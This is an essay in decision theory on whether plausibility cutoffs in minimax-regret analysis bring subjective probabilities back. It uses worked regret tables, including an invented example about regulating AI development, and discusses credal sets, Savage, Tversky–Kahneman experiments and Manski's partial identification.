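# Plausibility cutoffs in minimax-regret analysis and whether they bring subjective probabilities back

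## Minimax regret and the choice of scenarios

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among actions or policies when nobody can say how likely the possible futures are. The analyst lists the options and a set of scenarios, each describing a possible future in enough detail to work out how every option would do in it. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any option would have in that scenario. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Britain's electricity system operator has used it to recommend how much generating capacity to buy, and researchers have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and climate policy.

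In symbols, write u(x, s) for the payoff of option x in scenario s, and best(s) for the highest payoff that any option achieves in s. The regret of x in s is then

R(x, s) = best(s) − u(x, s),

which is zero for whichever option does best in s and never negative. For each option the analyst finds the largest value of R(x, s) over all the scenarios, and then takes the option for which that value is lowest. No probability enters the calculation.

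Analysts use minimax regret under deep uncertainty, when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the scenarios. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the term more broadly to include ignorance about which actions are available, what they lead to and how good or bad the outcomes would be. The missing probabilities are the part that matters for minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British home heating. By 2040 many homes may burn hydrogen, or most may run on electric heat pumps, depending on government action, technology and public attitudes. Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to put a probability on either.

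### Why analysts wanted a rule without probabilities

The rule came out of a dispute over what probability means. Many statisticians of the 1940s took a probability to be a frequency in repeated trials, so the probability of a one-off state of affairs was meaningless to them, but they still wanted to recommend actions. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed taking the action whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage replaced the result with regret in a 1951 paper, and Savage (1972), *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, explains why with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under Wald's rule the owner must throw the ladder away whatever an inspection shows, because trusting the inspection always leaves some chance of a fall. Minimizing the worst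 regret gives a more sensible answer. Throwing away a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, and using a defective one a regret of 9. If the inspection errs one time in twenty, trusting it has an average regret of 0.1 when the ladder is sound and 0.45 when it is defective. The worst regret is therefore 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away untested.

Infrastructure planners have more practical motives for using minimax regret, and Anderson and Zachary report two. First, the rule is cautious because it focuses on the worst that could follow from a choice, yet a general disaster in which every option does about equally badly does not determine the answer. Second, it gives public bodies a clear procedure that does not require officials to pick a probability for each scenario. These bodies' decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail, so an official who picked the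 probabilities could be suspected of favouring someone.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide how strictly to regulate the development of advanced AI. It can choose light rules, staged rules that tighten over time, or heavy rules from the start. Its analysts consider three scenarios. AI progress is slow in A, fast and benign in B, and fast and harmful in C. The payoffs below are invented and can be in any unit that measures how good a result is.

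| Payoff | A: slow | B: fast and benign | C: fast and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 12 | −60 |
| Staged rules | 7 | 9 | −20 |
| Heavy rules | 2 | 3 | −5 |

The best available payoffs are 10 in A, 12 in B and −5 in C. Each regret is the best payoff in the column minus the payoff itself.

| Regret | A | B | C | Largest, with C | Largest, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
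| Staged rules | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Heavy rules | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With C in the set, heavy rules win because their largest regret is 9, against 15 and 55 for the other options. With C removed, light rules win with no regret and heavy rules come last. The result therefore depends on whether C is included, whereas removing only A or only B would leave heavy rules in first place. The exact severity of C matters much less. Light rules would overtake heavy ones only if their payoff in C rose from −60 to above −14, so people who disagree widely about the size of the harm will still reach the same answer once they agree to include C.

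Minimax regret gives every scenario in the set its full effect, however far-fetched, and ignores all others. In the early 1950s, Savage illustrated this difficulty with an even-money bet that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same maximum regret, the stake. If the person may also choose by lottery, as Savage allows (unlike the example above), minimax regret recommends tossing a fair coin. Savage thought it obvious that one should bet against the engine's disappearance. The rule offers no way to use that knowledge except to remove the disappearance from the set.

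### How few scenarios decide a real case

Real analyses have many more than three scenarios, but the British electricity case suggests that a single scenario can still strongly affect the result. In 2015 National Grid had to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Its analysts used 19 scenarios: five core ones about how the system and demand would develop, and 14 variations on matters such as the severity of the winter. They priced each megawatt of capacity at £49,000 and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000. Anderson and Zachary show that minimax regret over all 19 scenarios gives the same answer, 47.8 gigawatts, as minimax regret over just two, those with the lowest and highest costs.

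Extra capacity increases the regret from overbuilding in the mild scenario and reduces the regret from shortages in the severe one, and the recommended capacity is where the two regrets are equal. National Grid could have changed the other 17 scenarios freely without changing the recommendation, so long as none became more extreme than these two. Both deciding scenarios came from the 14 variations rather than the core five. Anderson and Zachary prove a general version: when the decision sets n continuous quantities and the costs meet certain conditions on their shape, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. They conclude that planners who wanted to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with a "similarly arbitrary choice" of a very few scenarios. That seems right for cases of this kind, and the most influential scenarios are also the ones whose inclusion people are most likely to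 dispute.

### Why there has to be a boundary

Helgeson points out that decision rules start from a finished table, which somebody must first draw up. Minimax regret requires care in listing the options as well as the scenarios. If the worked example had a fourth option, a subsidy for faster AI development with payoffs of 0, 20 and −100, nobody following the rule would choose it, since its regret in C would be 95. But it would raise the best result in B from 12 to 20, and so raise the largest regret of heavy rules from 9 to 17. Minimax regret would then favour staged rules instead, with a largest regret of 15. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this by submitting proposals they do not expect to win. Officials can at least check whether such a proposal is feasible, but there is no comparable test for scenarios, which need only be imaginable.

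If a scenario only had to be imaginable to be included, the rule would stop working. Suppose that in scenario D a dormant machine intelligence wakes up and wrecks the economy if, and only if, parliament passes heavy rules. If heavy rules score −100 in D and the other two options score 0, heavy rules now have a largest regret of 100, and staged rules win. An equally far-fetched scenario that gives staged rules a regret of 200 makes light rules win. Any option x can be defeated in this way. For any rival y, someone can write a scenario in which y does best and x falls short of it by more than y's largest regret so far. The largest regret of x then exceeds that of y, so x cannot win. If every scenario that anyone could write is admitted, each option's regret has no upper limit, and the rule cannot rank the options.

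Only some absurd scenarios have this effect. If an asteroid destroys everything whatever the government does, all three options score the same, so every regret is zero and the scenario can stay in the set without harm. Scenarios cause trouble when the options score very differently, as they do in a story where light rules lead to C-like harm. A person has to separate serious warnings from tales about a sleeping machine, because the arithmetic can't distinguish them.

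Generating scenarios by computer does not remove the need for a plausibility cutoff. Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation, tests options against large numbers of simulated futures and looks for those with low regret across many of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which researchers compared policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. Before running the simulation, they used data and theory to limit each uncertain quantity to a plausible range. For instance, they kept the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs between 0 and 0.1, so the simulation included no future with a higher value.

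Savage also set a loose limit on which scenarios count. He found the rule tolerable, roughly, when it limits regret to an amount that is small compared with the losses other serious options could cause in states that common sense does not regard as "nearly incredible". When he adapted the rule to groups, with members' differing opinions in place of scenarios, he expected an investigator to include a wide range of opinions but leave out those that colleagues would agree were "utterly absurd". Savage could comfortably rely on such judgments because he had come to believe that probabilities are degrees of personal confidence, and that people have them even about one-off events. (In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had abandoned.) An analyst who adopts minimax regret because no such probabilities are available needs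 another account of what makes a scenario incredible.

### Three kinds of cutoff, and the charge against them

A plausibility cutoff is any rule that decides which scenarios, models or probability assignments enter the analysis. One kind admits only some probability assignments, such as those on which C is less likely than A, instead of giving C a single probability. The admitted assignments form a credal set. Another kind starts from a single baseline model and admits every alternative within a chosen distance, usually measured by relative entropy, which reflects how much one probability distribution differs from another. The third kind is expert screening, in which a panel or author team keeps the candidates it judges credible.

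The objection is that each of these brings back the subjective probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad make a closely related objection to robust satisficing, the norm of choosing whatever does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. They argue that comparing the widths of two ranges requires a measure, and that this measure behaves like a probability distribution that treats all futures as equally likely. They call this "smuggling in probabilities via the backdoor". That version of the objection does not apply to minimax regret, which does not involve counting scenarios. Adding ten near-copies of scenario A would not change the result of the worked example.

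The objection to minimax regret has to be about which scenarios are put on the list. Mogensen and Thorstad quote a standard definition of deep uncertainty, from a reference work in operations research, that describes people who can list several *plausible* alternatives but cannot rank them by perceived likelihood. Such people have already separated the plausible from the implausible, and it is hard to see how they could do that without judging likelihood. Similarly, when the government's analysts in the example decide whether to exclude C as too far-fetched, they seem to be judging whether it is very improbable. If so, the choice between light and heavy rules depends on a subjective probability after all, one so coarse that it has only two values, in and out.

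## Possible, plausible and probable

That conclusion follows only if "plausible" means something like "not very improbable". People who select scenarios use the word in several ways, some of which have little to do with probability. "Possible" and "probable" are easier to define.

A scenario is possible, relative to a body of knowledge, if nothing in that knowledge contradicts it. Possibility in this sense has no degrees. Almost every scenario is possible, including the sleeping machine of scenario D, so possibility can't serve as a cutoff.

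A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the addition rule. If two events cannot both happen, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

and an event that is certain has probability 1. It follows that the probability of a scenario and the probability of its not happening add up to 1, so they can't both be high. It also follows that a scenario is never more probable than anything it entails. Progress that is fast and harmful is fast, so "fast and harmful" cannot be more probable than "fast".

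Everyday plausibility need not obey either rule. Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, cites the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who holds that a claim and its negation can both be plausible. In Walton's example, an ancient legal puzzle, a weak man and a strong man each deny starting a fight. The weak man says he would hardly have attacked someone stronger, and the strong man says he would hardly have started a fight for which everyone was sure to blame him. Both denials are plausible, though one of the men must have started it. Welch concludes that the literature contains a family of related concepts of plausibility rather than a single one. Four of them matter for choosing scenarios.

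### Four meanings of "plausible"

On the simplest reading, a scenario is plausible if its probability is above some low threshold. Risk analysts have a corresponding rule, the de minimis principle, for ignoring risks whose probability is small enough. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson discuss this rule as a problem for the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. They ask what version of the precautionary principle could be kept if we accept the de minimis principle.

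A low minimum probability is an awkward test of plausibility for anyone who chose a decision rule because the probabilities were unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends acting on the worst case under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists. One is that knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure. Another is that the outcomes are "realistic", so that only credible threats count. If "realistic" means "above a minimum probability", Gardiner's decision-maker needs some of the knowledge that the other condition says is missing. Both conditions can still hold, because someone might be confident that a probability exceeds one in a thousand and have no idea by how much. But that confidence is itself a judgment about probability, so anyone who uses this test has accepted that cutoffs bring subjective probabilities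 back.

A different reading makes plausibility a matter of support from evidence or from a known mechanism. The bioethicist David Resnik took this view in a 2003 paper on whether the precautionary principle is unscientific. His version of the principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that one should take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate threats that are plausible and serious. He applied a similar version to doctors and patients who lack evidence about the outcomes of their choices in *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004). A threat is plausible, for Resnik, when there are scientific arguments for the hypothesis behind it. Those arguments can appeal to

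- coherence
- explanatory power
- analogy
- precedence
- precision
- simplicity.

Resnik insists that plausibility is different from even minimal probability. He says people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible that it will ever happen. A physicist could grant that a proposed chain of events breaks no known law and resembles others that do occur, and still expect it never to happen.

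An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how a judgment of this sort could settle a minimax-regret choice. A lake is dying, nobody fully understands why, and officials can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions: the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover either way, or it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the iron's side effects on land animals as −5. The largest possible regret is 5 for adding the iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the iron. If the officials rejected the opinion that iron works, doing nothing would have no regret at all. The choice depends on whether that opinion has enough support to count, and nobody in the example gives it a probability.

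Some theories that start from evidence disagree with Resnik's. Welch describes Nicholas Rescher's proposal that a claim is as plausible as its most reliable source. If three sources with reliabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 support a claim, its plausibility is normally 0.7. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence, the plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the degree of belief that the evidence gives to its negation. A scenario that nobody has studied therefore has the maximum plausibility of 1, because no evidence counts against it. The same scenario would probably fail Resnik's criteria, because there is no argument in its favour.

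Plausibility can also be an ordering without numbers. In *Plausibility Measures*, the computer scientists Friedman and Halpern (2013) define a plausibility measure as anything that assigns each event a value from a partially ordered set. The values might be "low", "medium" and "high". "Partially ordered" means that some pairs of values may have no ranking, so an analyst can decline to compare two scenarios. Welch states the conditions in terms of claims: a contradiction has the lowest plausibility, a tautology has the highest, and if q implies r, then q is at most as plausible as r. Probabilities meet these conditions, so they are a special case, as are Dempster-Shafer belief functions and possibility measures, which assign degrees of possibility.

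Welch builds a decision rule on such comparisons. Suppose one state of the world favours option 1 and another favours option 2. The rule compares the plausibility of the two states and the value of the two favourable outcomes. If both comparisons favour the same option, or one is a tie, the rule picks an option. If they conflict, as they do in two of the nine possible combinations, it returns "no decision". Rare disasters tend to produce this conflict. In the worked example, scenario C may be less plausible than B, but heavy rules beat light ones by 55 in C, while light rules beat heavy ones by only 9 in B. (These figures are gaps between options, whereas Welch compares the outcomes themselves, but the difficulty is the same.) An ordering isn't enough to determine whether the larger stake makes up for the lower plausibility. Minimax regret doesn't require that judgement, because once C is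 on the list its plausibility no longer matters. So a plausibility ordering might be enough to draw up the list even when it isn't enough to make the decision.

Scenario planners often use "plausible" in a more social sense. They develop a few accounts of the future with the managers or officials who will use them, and they call a scenario plausible if that group, after discussion, is willing to take it seriously. *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) and *Towards a Clarification of Probability, Possibility and Plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) examine how people in this field use the terms. Defining plausibility by agreement is practical because officials rarely act on a scenario they consider silly. But the choice of scenarios then depends on who takes part, and two groups with the same evidence could draw up different lists without either having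 made a mistake.

### An event with a mechanism and no precedent

In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents. Engineers could trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies might lead to a large release of radiation, though no commercial plant in the country had ever had one. The study put the risk of an early death from 100 commercial reactors at 2 in 10 billion a year. In a passage Welch quotes, a review committee later reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities for accident sequences were too high or too low, and that their error bounds were greatly understated.

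A low probability threshold is not a reliable way to decide which accident sequences to include here, because an analyst who dropped every sequence below one in a million a year would have relied on numbers that the reviewers could not check. Resnik's criteria do better, since the sequences had explanatory power, were precise, and had analogies in smaller failures of the same components. An ordering could also work, as long as someone was prepared to say that a given sequence was at least as plausible as another already on the list. A negotiated judgment could include or exclude the sequences, depending on who took part. A group made up mostly of reactor operators might well have settled on a shorter list than a group of people living next to the plants.

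### An event with a frequency and no mechanism

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. About one mother in ten died in the first, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about one in twenty-five in the second. The hospital had these figures for years before there was an accepted explanation. Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime, but many colleagues still rejected his explanation, partly because they knew of no way for the doctors' hands to cause the disease.

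A low probability threshold works best in a case like childbed fever, where the frequency supplies the probability directly. A screen that required a known mechanism would have excluded a danger that was killing women every week. According to the encyclopedia, regulators made a similar error with asbestos when they disregarded its possible link to lung disease for lack of proof that one caused the other. Resnik's list avoids this problem because it includes precedence, and childbed fever had many precedents. But the list has no rule for weighing precedence against explanatory power. Resnik calls the criteria for a reasonable response neither exhaustive nor necessary, and if the criteria for plausibility are equally loose, two careful people could apply them to a borderline case and disagree. International bodies use even looser wording. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile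 Phone and Base Station* reports that a UNESCO expert group concluded that the grounds for precaution must be "plausible or tenable".

### A detailed story and the bare claim it entails

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this case in experiments published in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In the best known, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second statement, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

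The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57 per cent still rated it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist.

Another experiment comes closer to scenario selection. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual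 contradicted himself, but the group that read the more detailed story gave an average more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which seems to have made the break easier to believe.

Gerd Gigerenzer and others object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible", so people who choose the longer description of Linda may be answering a sensible question about which description fits her better. Some of the students may therefore not have made an error in probability. But the objection also suggests a problem for the designer of a screen, because a panel asked which scenarios are plausible would be answering the same question about fit.

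Screening scenarios by how convincing they feel can therefore rank them in ways that violate the rules of probability. With the Istanbul averages and a cutoff of 0.3 per cent, a panel would have admitted the invasion followed by a diplomatic break and left out the break itself. In a minimax-regret analysis, the list would then contain only one route to a break in relations, so an option that guarded only against an invasion of Poland would look better than it should. Similarly, if the only version of scenario C on the government's list were a vivid story about a stolen AI model, rules against theft might appear to solve the whole problem.

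People are less likely to judge a combination of conditions more common than one of those conditions alone when they are asked about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants about a health survey of men, and 65 per cent gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made this error. But a panel can't easily count cases of an event with no precedent, and disputes are often about such events.

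Resnik's criteria are vulnerable here because they treat precision and explanatory power as virtues in a hypothesis, and the detailed story has more of both. A panel could apply the criteria carefully, with no confusion about probability, and still grade the story above the bare claim. Such grading is reasonable for deciding which hypotheses to investigate, but using it as a cutoff gives incoherent results, because the story cannot come true unless the bare claim does too. The solution is to require that any list containing a scenario also cover the broader claims that scenario entails. Friedman and Halpern's plausibility measures include this requirement, since they make a claim at most as plausible as anything it implies.

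That condition creates a problem that also arises with probability. Adding detail to a scenario can lower its plausibility but never raise it. Someone who wants C off the list could split it into fifty detailed versions, each with its own year, company and type of accident, and show that each falls below the cutoff. So for a screen to be coherent, analysts also have to fix how finely scenarios are described before judging them.

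### When an ordering turns into a probability

Graded support could in principle provide a cutoff without a numerical probability if the panel settled in advance which combinations of mechanism, precedent and analogy are enough. A plain ordering could also do so if it had a benchmark, such as "leave out anything less plausible than a repeat of the worst accident on record". A negotiated list has no standard of its own, so whether it is coherent depends on what the negotiators mean by plausible. Some critics would reply that leaving a scenario out is a probability judgment whatever reason the panel gives, an argument that needs separate treatment.

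Deep uncertainty, by the definition Mogensen and Thorstad quote, rules out ranking the alternatives by likelihood. A partial ordering respects this because it can leave some alternatives unranked against each other. The government's analysts could place A, B and C above scenario D, the sleeping machine, without ranking A, B and C against one another.

How close an ordering comes to probability depends on how it treats combinations of events. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) uses plausibility measures with an abstract operation in place of addition. When A and B cannot both happen, this operation combines their plausibilities to give the plausibility of "A or B". If the operation is ordinary addition, the result is probability. If it takes the larger of the two values, the result is a possibility measure, and in general no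 probability can reproduce its ordering. Suppose scenario A is the most plausible, B is next and C is last. Then "A or B" and "A or C" are equally plausible, since both take their value from A. A probability that agreed would have to make B and C equal, although B ranks above C.

Logicians use orderings that behave in this way. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* applies them to statements such as "birds typically fly", and shows that a standard set of rules for such reasoning holds exactly when the ordering is "qualitative". This means that if A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, and no two of them can happen together, then A is more plausible than "B or C". Probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent break this rule. With a qualitative ordering, a panel that rejects a hundred scenarios one by one, each less plausible than its benchmark, may also dismiss all hundred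 together. If plausibility is probability and each rejected scenario has a chance of 0.9 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them will happen. I would not call a qualitative ordering a mistake, but a panel that uses one to exclude threats needs some reason to think that small chances do not add up.

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, looked for conditions under which an ordering would match some probability. He required it to rank every pair of events consistently, and to keep the ranking of two events unchanged when the same separate event is added to both. These conditions are enough for four scenarios or fewer. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959), in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets*, showed that they fail for five. Number the scenarios 1 to 5 and suppose that an analyst makes four judgments:

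- "1 or 3" is more plausible than 4.
- "1 or 4" is more plausible than "2 or 3".
- "3 or 4" is more plausible than "1 or 5".
- "2 or 5" is more plausible than "1, 3 or 4".

An ordering can contain all four judgments and still meet de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities can match it. If they did, the probabilities of the more plausible sides would add up to more than those of the less plausible sides. The two totals are equal, because each counts scenarios 1, 3 and 4 twice and scenarios 2 and 5 once. For a finite list with every pair ranked, matching probabilities exist when the ordering contains no conflict of this kind.

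Even then, many assignments of probabilities may fit the ordering. If the analysts say only that A is more plausible than B and B more plausible than C, the probability of C could be anything from zero up to one third. Comparisons with coin tosses narrow the range. An analyst who finds C less plausible than five heads in a row, but more plausible than six, has placed its probability between 1 in 64 and 1 in 32, or roughly 1.6 and 3.1 per cent. Savage proved that if a consistent ordering can be refined in this way without limit, exactly one assignment of probabilities agrees with it. A panel that excludes whatever is less plausible than ten heads in a row has therefore set a probability threshold of 1 in 1,024, even if it never states the number. To avoid a numerical probability, it would have to compare scenarios only with one another.

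## Credal sets and limits on probability

An analyst who cannot give scenario C a probability may still be willing to say that it is at most 20 per cent likely. The probability distributions over the scenarios that satisfy this limit form a credal set. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define a credal set as a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a limit of 20 per cent allows a probability of exactly 20 per cent.

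Bradley defends credal sets in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* on the ground that evidence often supports a range of probabilities better than it supports any single number in that range. He argues that a precise distribution can suggest more certainty than anyone has, and can lead decision-makers to look for the best possible policy when their evidence is too weak to identify one.

### Minimax regret as the widest case

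Write p(s) for the probability of scenario s. The expected regret of option x is then

p(A) × R(x, A) + p(B) × R(x, B) + p(C) × R(x, C).

For each option, the analyst finds the largest value of this sum over all distributions in the credal set, then chooses the option whose largest value is lowest.

If the set contains every distribution, the result is ordinary minimax regret. The expected regret of x is a weighted average of its regrets in the individual scenarios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A distribution that assigns probability 1 to the scenario with the largest regret reaches that limit, so x's maximum expected regret equals its maximum regret across scenarios.

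Excluding C from the list is also a choice of credal set, one that contains only distributions giving C probability zero. An analyst who says "C has probability at most c" can therefore choose any point between excluding C (c = 0) and fully including it (c = 1).

### A limit on scenario C

The regrets in the example were 0, 0 and 55 for light rules in scenarios A, B and C, 3, 3 and 15 for staged rules, and 8, 9 and 0 for heavy rules. With a limit of c on the probability of C, the largest expected regrets are

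- 55c for light rules
- 3 + 12c for staged rules
- 9 for heavy rules.

Light and staged rules have their highest expected regret when the probability of C is at its limit, c. That regret is 55c for light rules and 3 + 12c for staged rules. Heavy rules have their highest expected regret, 9, when B is certain, which the limit always permits. Light rules therefore have the lowest maximum expected regret when c is below 3/43, or about 7 per cent, staged rules when c is between 3/43 and 50 per cent, and heavy rules when c is above 50 per cent.

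This calculation, called the scenario measure here, compares each option with the best one in each scenario, as if the government could have known which scenario was coming. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, mentions a rule of this type, minimizing the maximum average regret, for planners who can supply only part of a probability distribution. Nakharutai and colleagues instead calculate, for each distribution, how much better the best single option would have done on average under that distribution. This distribution measure compares the government with one that knew the probabilities but had to choose before learning the scenario.

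The distribution measure moves the switch points. If C has probability p, light rules have an expected regret of 55p and staged rules have one of 3 + 12p, so light rules do worse than staged rules by 43p − 3. The largest regret for light rules is therefore 43c − 3 when c is between 3/43 and 25 per cent. When c is above 25 per cent, heavy rules are the better alternative, and the largest regret for light rules is 63c − 8. Staged rules have a largest regret of 3 when c is at most 40 per cent, because C might have no chance of happening, in which case light rules would have been better by 3. When c is above 40 per cent, their largest regret is 20c − 5, because heavy rules could have been better by that much. The largest regret for heavy rules is still 9. Minimax regret therefore favours light rules until c reaches 6/43, or about 14 per cent, where 43c − 3 equals 3. It then favours staged rules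 until c reaches 70 per cent, where 20c − 5 equals 9.

| Limit on C | Scenario measure: light, staged, heavy | Winner | Distribution measure: light, staged, heavy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75, 3.6, 9 | Light | 0, 3, 9 | Light |
| 10% | 5.5, 4.2, 9 | Staged | 1.3, 3, 9 | Light |
| 30% | 16.5, 6.6, 9 | Staged | 10.9, 3, 9 | Staged |
| 60% | 33, 10.2, 9 | Heavy | 29.8, 7, 9 | Staged |
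| 80% | 44, 12.6, 9 | Heavy | 42.4, 11, 9 | Heavy |

Two analysts who agree that C is at most 10 per cent likely, and who both minimize the largest regret, can still recommend different policies if they measure regret differently. On the scenario measure, light and staged rules both have their largest regret when the probability of C is at its 10 per cent limit, so lower probabilities do not affect the comparison between them. On the distribution measure, staged rules have their largest regret when C has probability zero, which favours light rules.

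The distribution measure seems fairer to a government that could not have known which scenario would occur. But it treats the probability of C as a fact that the government could have got right, and some people doubt that a one-off scenario has such a probability. The scenario measure relies less on this assumption, because it uses the distributions only as weights on the original regrets.

Some options can be discarded without calculating regret. If c is below 25 per cent, staged rules have a better expected result than heavy rules under every admitted distribution, so heavy rules can be discarded. If c is below 7 per cent, light rules beat both staged and heavy rules under every admitted distribution. Nakharutai and colleagues call an option maximal if no rival beats it under every distribution in the set, and they use regret to shorten the list when too many maximal options remain.

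### Sets that come from comparisons

A credal set can start from a comparison of probabilities instead of a number. In one example, Nakharutai and colleagues require state 3 to be no more probable than state 1 and to have a probability of at most 30 per cent. These limits change the minimax-regret choice from an option with payoffs of 2, 7 and 4 in the three states to one with payoffs of 5, 4 and 3, which is not the best in any state.

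A ranking of probabilities can be enough to settle the choice. If the government's analysts say only that A is at least as probable as B, and B at least as probable as C, the credal set contains every distribution that respects this order. Each policy's largest expected regret then occurs at one of the set's three corners: A certain, A and B equally probable with no chance of C, or all three equally probable. Staged rules have the smallest maximum expected regret on both measures: 7 on the scenario measure, against 18.3 for light rules and 8.5 for heavy rules, and 3 on the distribution measure, against 12.7 and 8.5.

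The ordering implies that C is at most one-third likely, although nobody has stated a numerical probability. The analysts have still compared probabilities, however. People who face deep uncertainty in the strict sense cannot even rank the scenarios this way, so they need another basis for the credal set.

### Reliability thresholds and advisers

In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) proposed selecting probability distributions by the quality of the information behind them. In their example, Miss Julie may bet on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects an even contest, but she knows nothing about either player in another. If pressed, she would give each player an even chance in both matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to accept a bet on the first match and refuse the same bet on the second.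 A single probability of one half cannot express the difference in what she knows about the two matches.

Their rule works as follows:

1. List the probability distributions that are compatible with what the person knows.
2. Grade each one for epistemic reliability, meaning how much good information supports it.
3. Set a minimum grade and discard the distributions below it.
4. For each option, find the lowest expected payoff under the distributions that remain, and choose the option for which this is highest.

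For the match she knows well, Miss Julie keeps only distributions near one half, so a bet at slightly favourable odds looks good. For the other match she keeps a wide range, so the bet looks bad at the unfavourable end. A follow-up paper, *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1983), compared the theory with experimental evidence on how people choose when probabilities are uncertain. The theory's last step maximizes the worst expected payoff, but an analyst can keep the first three steps and minimize the largest expected regret instead.

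The rule uses grades of reliability only to sort distributions into those that pass and those that fail. The grades therefore need not add up to any particular total, and a grade need not be the probability that a distribution is correct. If the grades were such probabilities, the analyst could use them as weights to average the distributions, and a single distribution would replace the set.

The minimum grade still has a large effect. Suppose the government's analysts have three estimates of the probability of C: 2 per cent from good evidence, 10 per cent from weaker evidence, and 60 per cent from a single unusual argument. They have no view on how to divide the remaining probability between A and B. On the scenario measure, a minimum grade that keeps only the first estimate leads to light rules, one that keeps the first two leads to staged rules, and one that keeps all three leads to heavy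 rules. Someone has to set the minimum grade, and later theories let it vary with the stakes.

A government can also build the set from what its advisers accept. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of C between 1 and 6 per cent, another between 3 and 20, and another between 5 and 60. All three accept that it lies between 1 and 60 per cent, and on the scenario measure that range selects heavy rules. If the government keeps only the probabilities that fall within every adviser's range, it is left with 5 to 6 per cent, which selects light rules. The wide range is safer, since it contains the truth if at least one adviser is right. But anyone who wants heavy rules can get them by adding one sufficiently worried adviser. Savage had the same difficulty when he used a group's opinions in place of scenarios, and he excluded the absurd ones.

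### Bounds from data

The econometrician Charles Manski has spent more than three decades studying what researchers can learn from data when they make few assumptions. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its logically possible values to a smaller range, but not to a single value. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends using such ranges with rules like minimax regret, so that a planner does not have to pick one theory and reject others that fit the evidence equally well.

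Missing data provide the simplest case. Suppose that a fraction r of the people in a random sample answer a poll, and a fraction s of those who answer support a candidate. The candidate's true support is

r × s + (1 − r) × m,

where m is support among the people who did not answer. Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, true support lies between r × s and r × s + (1 − r). The width of this range is the share of people who did not answer, and a larger sample with the same response rate does not reduce it.

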